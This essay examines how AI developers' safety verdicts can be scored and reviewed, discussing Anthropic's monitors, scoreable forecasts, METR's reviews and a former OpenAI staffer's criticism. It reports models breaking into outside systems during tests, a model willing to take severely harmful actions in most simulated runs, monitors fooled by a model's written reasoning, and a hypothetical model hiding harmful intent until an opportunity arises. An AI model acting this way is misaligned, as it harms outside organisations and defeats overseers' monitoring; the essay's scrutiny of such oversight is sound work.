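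One group of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These monitors read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on it. The August argument depends heavily on models being bad at covert action, but the first group would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour even though the model wasn't trying to conceal anything. When a model reasons its way to a false conclusion, or merely writes as though it has, a monitor that relies on that reasoning can make the same mistake.

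The fourth incident raises the most doubt about the earlier verdicts. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August and learned from it that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The evidence was therefore already in the company's records when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February. It might not have changed the rating, since it involved an unfinished model in an unusual test. But the February argument relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models, and the discovery shows that Anthropic could overlook such a sign in its own records.

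An event can also count against a verdict without contradicting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thought there was a 1% chance that Anthropic had badly misjudged its models, and that such incidents were five times as likely if it had as if it hadn't. After the incidents, the chance would be about 4.8%. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may be an adjustment of roughly this size, but without numbers nobody can tell whether it was too large or too small.

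### Forecasts that could be scored

Developers could make forecasts about events that are common enough to count. Each would need a probability or an expected number, a closing date, and somebody other than the forecaster to settle it. Some possibilities are:

| Forecast | Who settles it, and how |
|---|---|
| The number of confirmed break-ins to outside systems in the next six months | An outside team, using a search method fixed in advance |
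| The chance that someone finds, within 90 days of release, a kind of misbehaviour worse than any in the system card | A panel that agrees on a severity scale beforehand |
| The rate of a named failure per 100,000 real conversations | The same grader as in the forecast, plus people rereading a random sample |
| The share of planted attacks that monitors will catch next quarter | Testers who had no part in building the monitors |

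OpenAI has already made forecasts of the third kind in the replay experiments by Williams and colleagues, which tested resolution directly by comparing those forecasts with a forecast that nothing would change. Anthropic could do something similar by publishing a predicted range for its next model before testing it on the simulated copies of the PyPI incident. In that task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

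Incident counts can show fairly quickly that a forecast was bad. Suppose a developer expects four incidents in six months and nine occur. If the incidents are independent and the forecast was correct, there was only about a 2% chance of nine or more. But the count depends on how hard people look. A forecast about Anthropic's break-ins would have been checked against a count of three in July and four after the wider search. The UK AI Security Institute also reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident. A developer that searched less would appear to have forecast better, so the forecast has to come with an agreed search method.

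A forecast also has to be worded so that people who disagree about what happened can still agree on whether it came true. If Anthropic had forecast the number of incidents due to misalignment, it might have counted none in July, when it considered the incidents operational failures, and at least three a few weeks later. "Unauthorised access to another organisation's system" is easier to check than "misaligned behaviour", because nobody has to decide what the model believed.

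A good score on such forecasts would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Two assessors who agreed on the rate of everyday failures would get the same score for predicting them, even if their estimates of the chance of a disaster differed a hundredfold. Someone whose 10% forecasts come true a tenth of the time may still be badly wrong when forecasting a 0.1% chance. Disasters may also have different causes from everyday failures. A reckless model would cause small incidents too, but a model waiting for a good opportunity to do harm might cause none, and until that opportunity came its developer would score well.

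A developer whose forecasts were correct for one generation of models may still be wrong about the next. thezvi expects tipping points in what models attempt. A model that understands the consequences of being caught may avoid a harmful strategy long after it becomes capable of it, then adopt it once the strategy is likely enough to work. Past rates of the behavior wouldn't predict the change. All of a developer's forecasts about one generation may also rest on a single assumption, such as that models can't hide their reasoning, in which case fifty correct forecasts might reflect only one lucky guess.

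If a developer repeatedly underestimates ordinary incidents, which it can observe and practise on, outsiders have good reason to distrust its estimate of rare ones. Success at predicting ordinary incidents is weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

### Who marks the work

A developer that rates its own model chooses the evidence, writes the argument and earns money from the model. This can affect the result even if the developer is honest. Staff who have worked for months towards a release may stop looking for problems a little too early, or accept the milder of two explanations. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins was the milder one, although the company later corrected it itself and attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the break-ins quickly.

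An internal team and METR each reviewed the 2025 pilot report. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of data from earlier alignment assessments, and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public couldn't see (METR, 2025). Both reviewers accepted the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticism but published before settling every dispute because they thought the findings were timely.

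METR reached a similar view of the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, so it was only partly endorsing Anthropic's argument. A developer can't use such a record to justify a release, because the record doesn't exist until afterwards. METR also did not know about the January break-in, which Anthropic had not yet found. The break-in involved an early version of the model in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but the lack of major incidents in public use turned out to be a less complete guide to the model than it seemed.

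METR was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's work. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published one version of the review for the original text and another for Anthropic's update, and explained the differences in an appendix. METR's criticism suggests that outside reviewers don't simply approve what a developer sends them. However, finding the support inadequate doesn't show that the risk is high.

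Outside reviewers still depend on the company for access, and often for the invitation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews only in April 2026, and Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. The trust did not use this power for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. The August report did include a review by a Claude model, which raised the concern that Anthropic's training might be overfitting its alignment tests. The review's criticism is reassuring, but a Claude model is a poor substitute for an independent reader when the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

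METR has wider access in its investigation of the break-ins. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, before the investigation had properly begun.

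Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for longer periods, could check more than reviewers who arrive after the verdict and see mainly the evidence that the company chose to include. They could record the company's expectations before a test, see results left out of the published report, and notice if staff redefine an incident after it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much the evaluators help will depend on whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes, who pays them, and who can end their access.

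Regular reporting would make incidents easier to count. Anthropic says it is setting up a process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour outside system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI also has a framework for reporting misalignment. Fixed criteria would let outsiders compare one period with the next. If a company can decide case by case what to report, a fall in the number of reports might reflect either better behaviour or a higher threshold for reporting.

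David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had led the drafting of its current framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argues that OpenAI moves from launch to launch too quickly to take the care it needs, and starts out too optimistic about fixing problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

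Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. In the passages thezvi quotes, he says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also asks that, before anyone builds much more capable systems, new science ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. In an interview, he said of alignment that "we don't know how".

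Robinson's account bears more on how far readers can trust system cards in general than on whether any particular card was false, which he doesn't appear to claim. If the person in charge of the reports thinks the underlying science is missing, careful writing can't make up for that, and readers should treat any reassuring tone with caution. Robinson is one former employee who saw one part of the company. But he had little to gain commercially from saying this, and at least one former colleague, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, called the central criticism "substantial and correct", adding that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

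OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, Mint reports. OpenAI had paused some training that summer, which supports the claim about pausing. Neither statement addresses Robinson's point that nobody yet knows how to make sure a more capable model is aligned.

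The exchange also revived an argument about whether companies should learn from events at all. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, or releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong. Miles Brundage, who says he regrets helping to popularise the idea, accepts that some lessons only come from experience. He objects to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up the release without speeding up the learning. roon, the OpenAI employee, replied that if further scaling has turned out to be too dangerous, iterative deployment is how people found out. thezvi's account quotes both. roon's argument holds for failures like those of 2026, which people survived and could study, but not for the failures that Anthropic's ratings are about, because a company may not get to revise its estimate after one of those.
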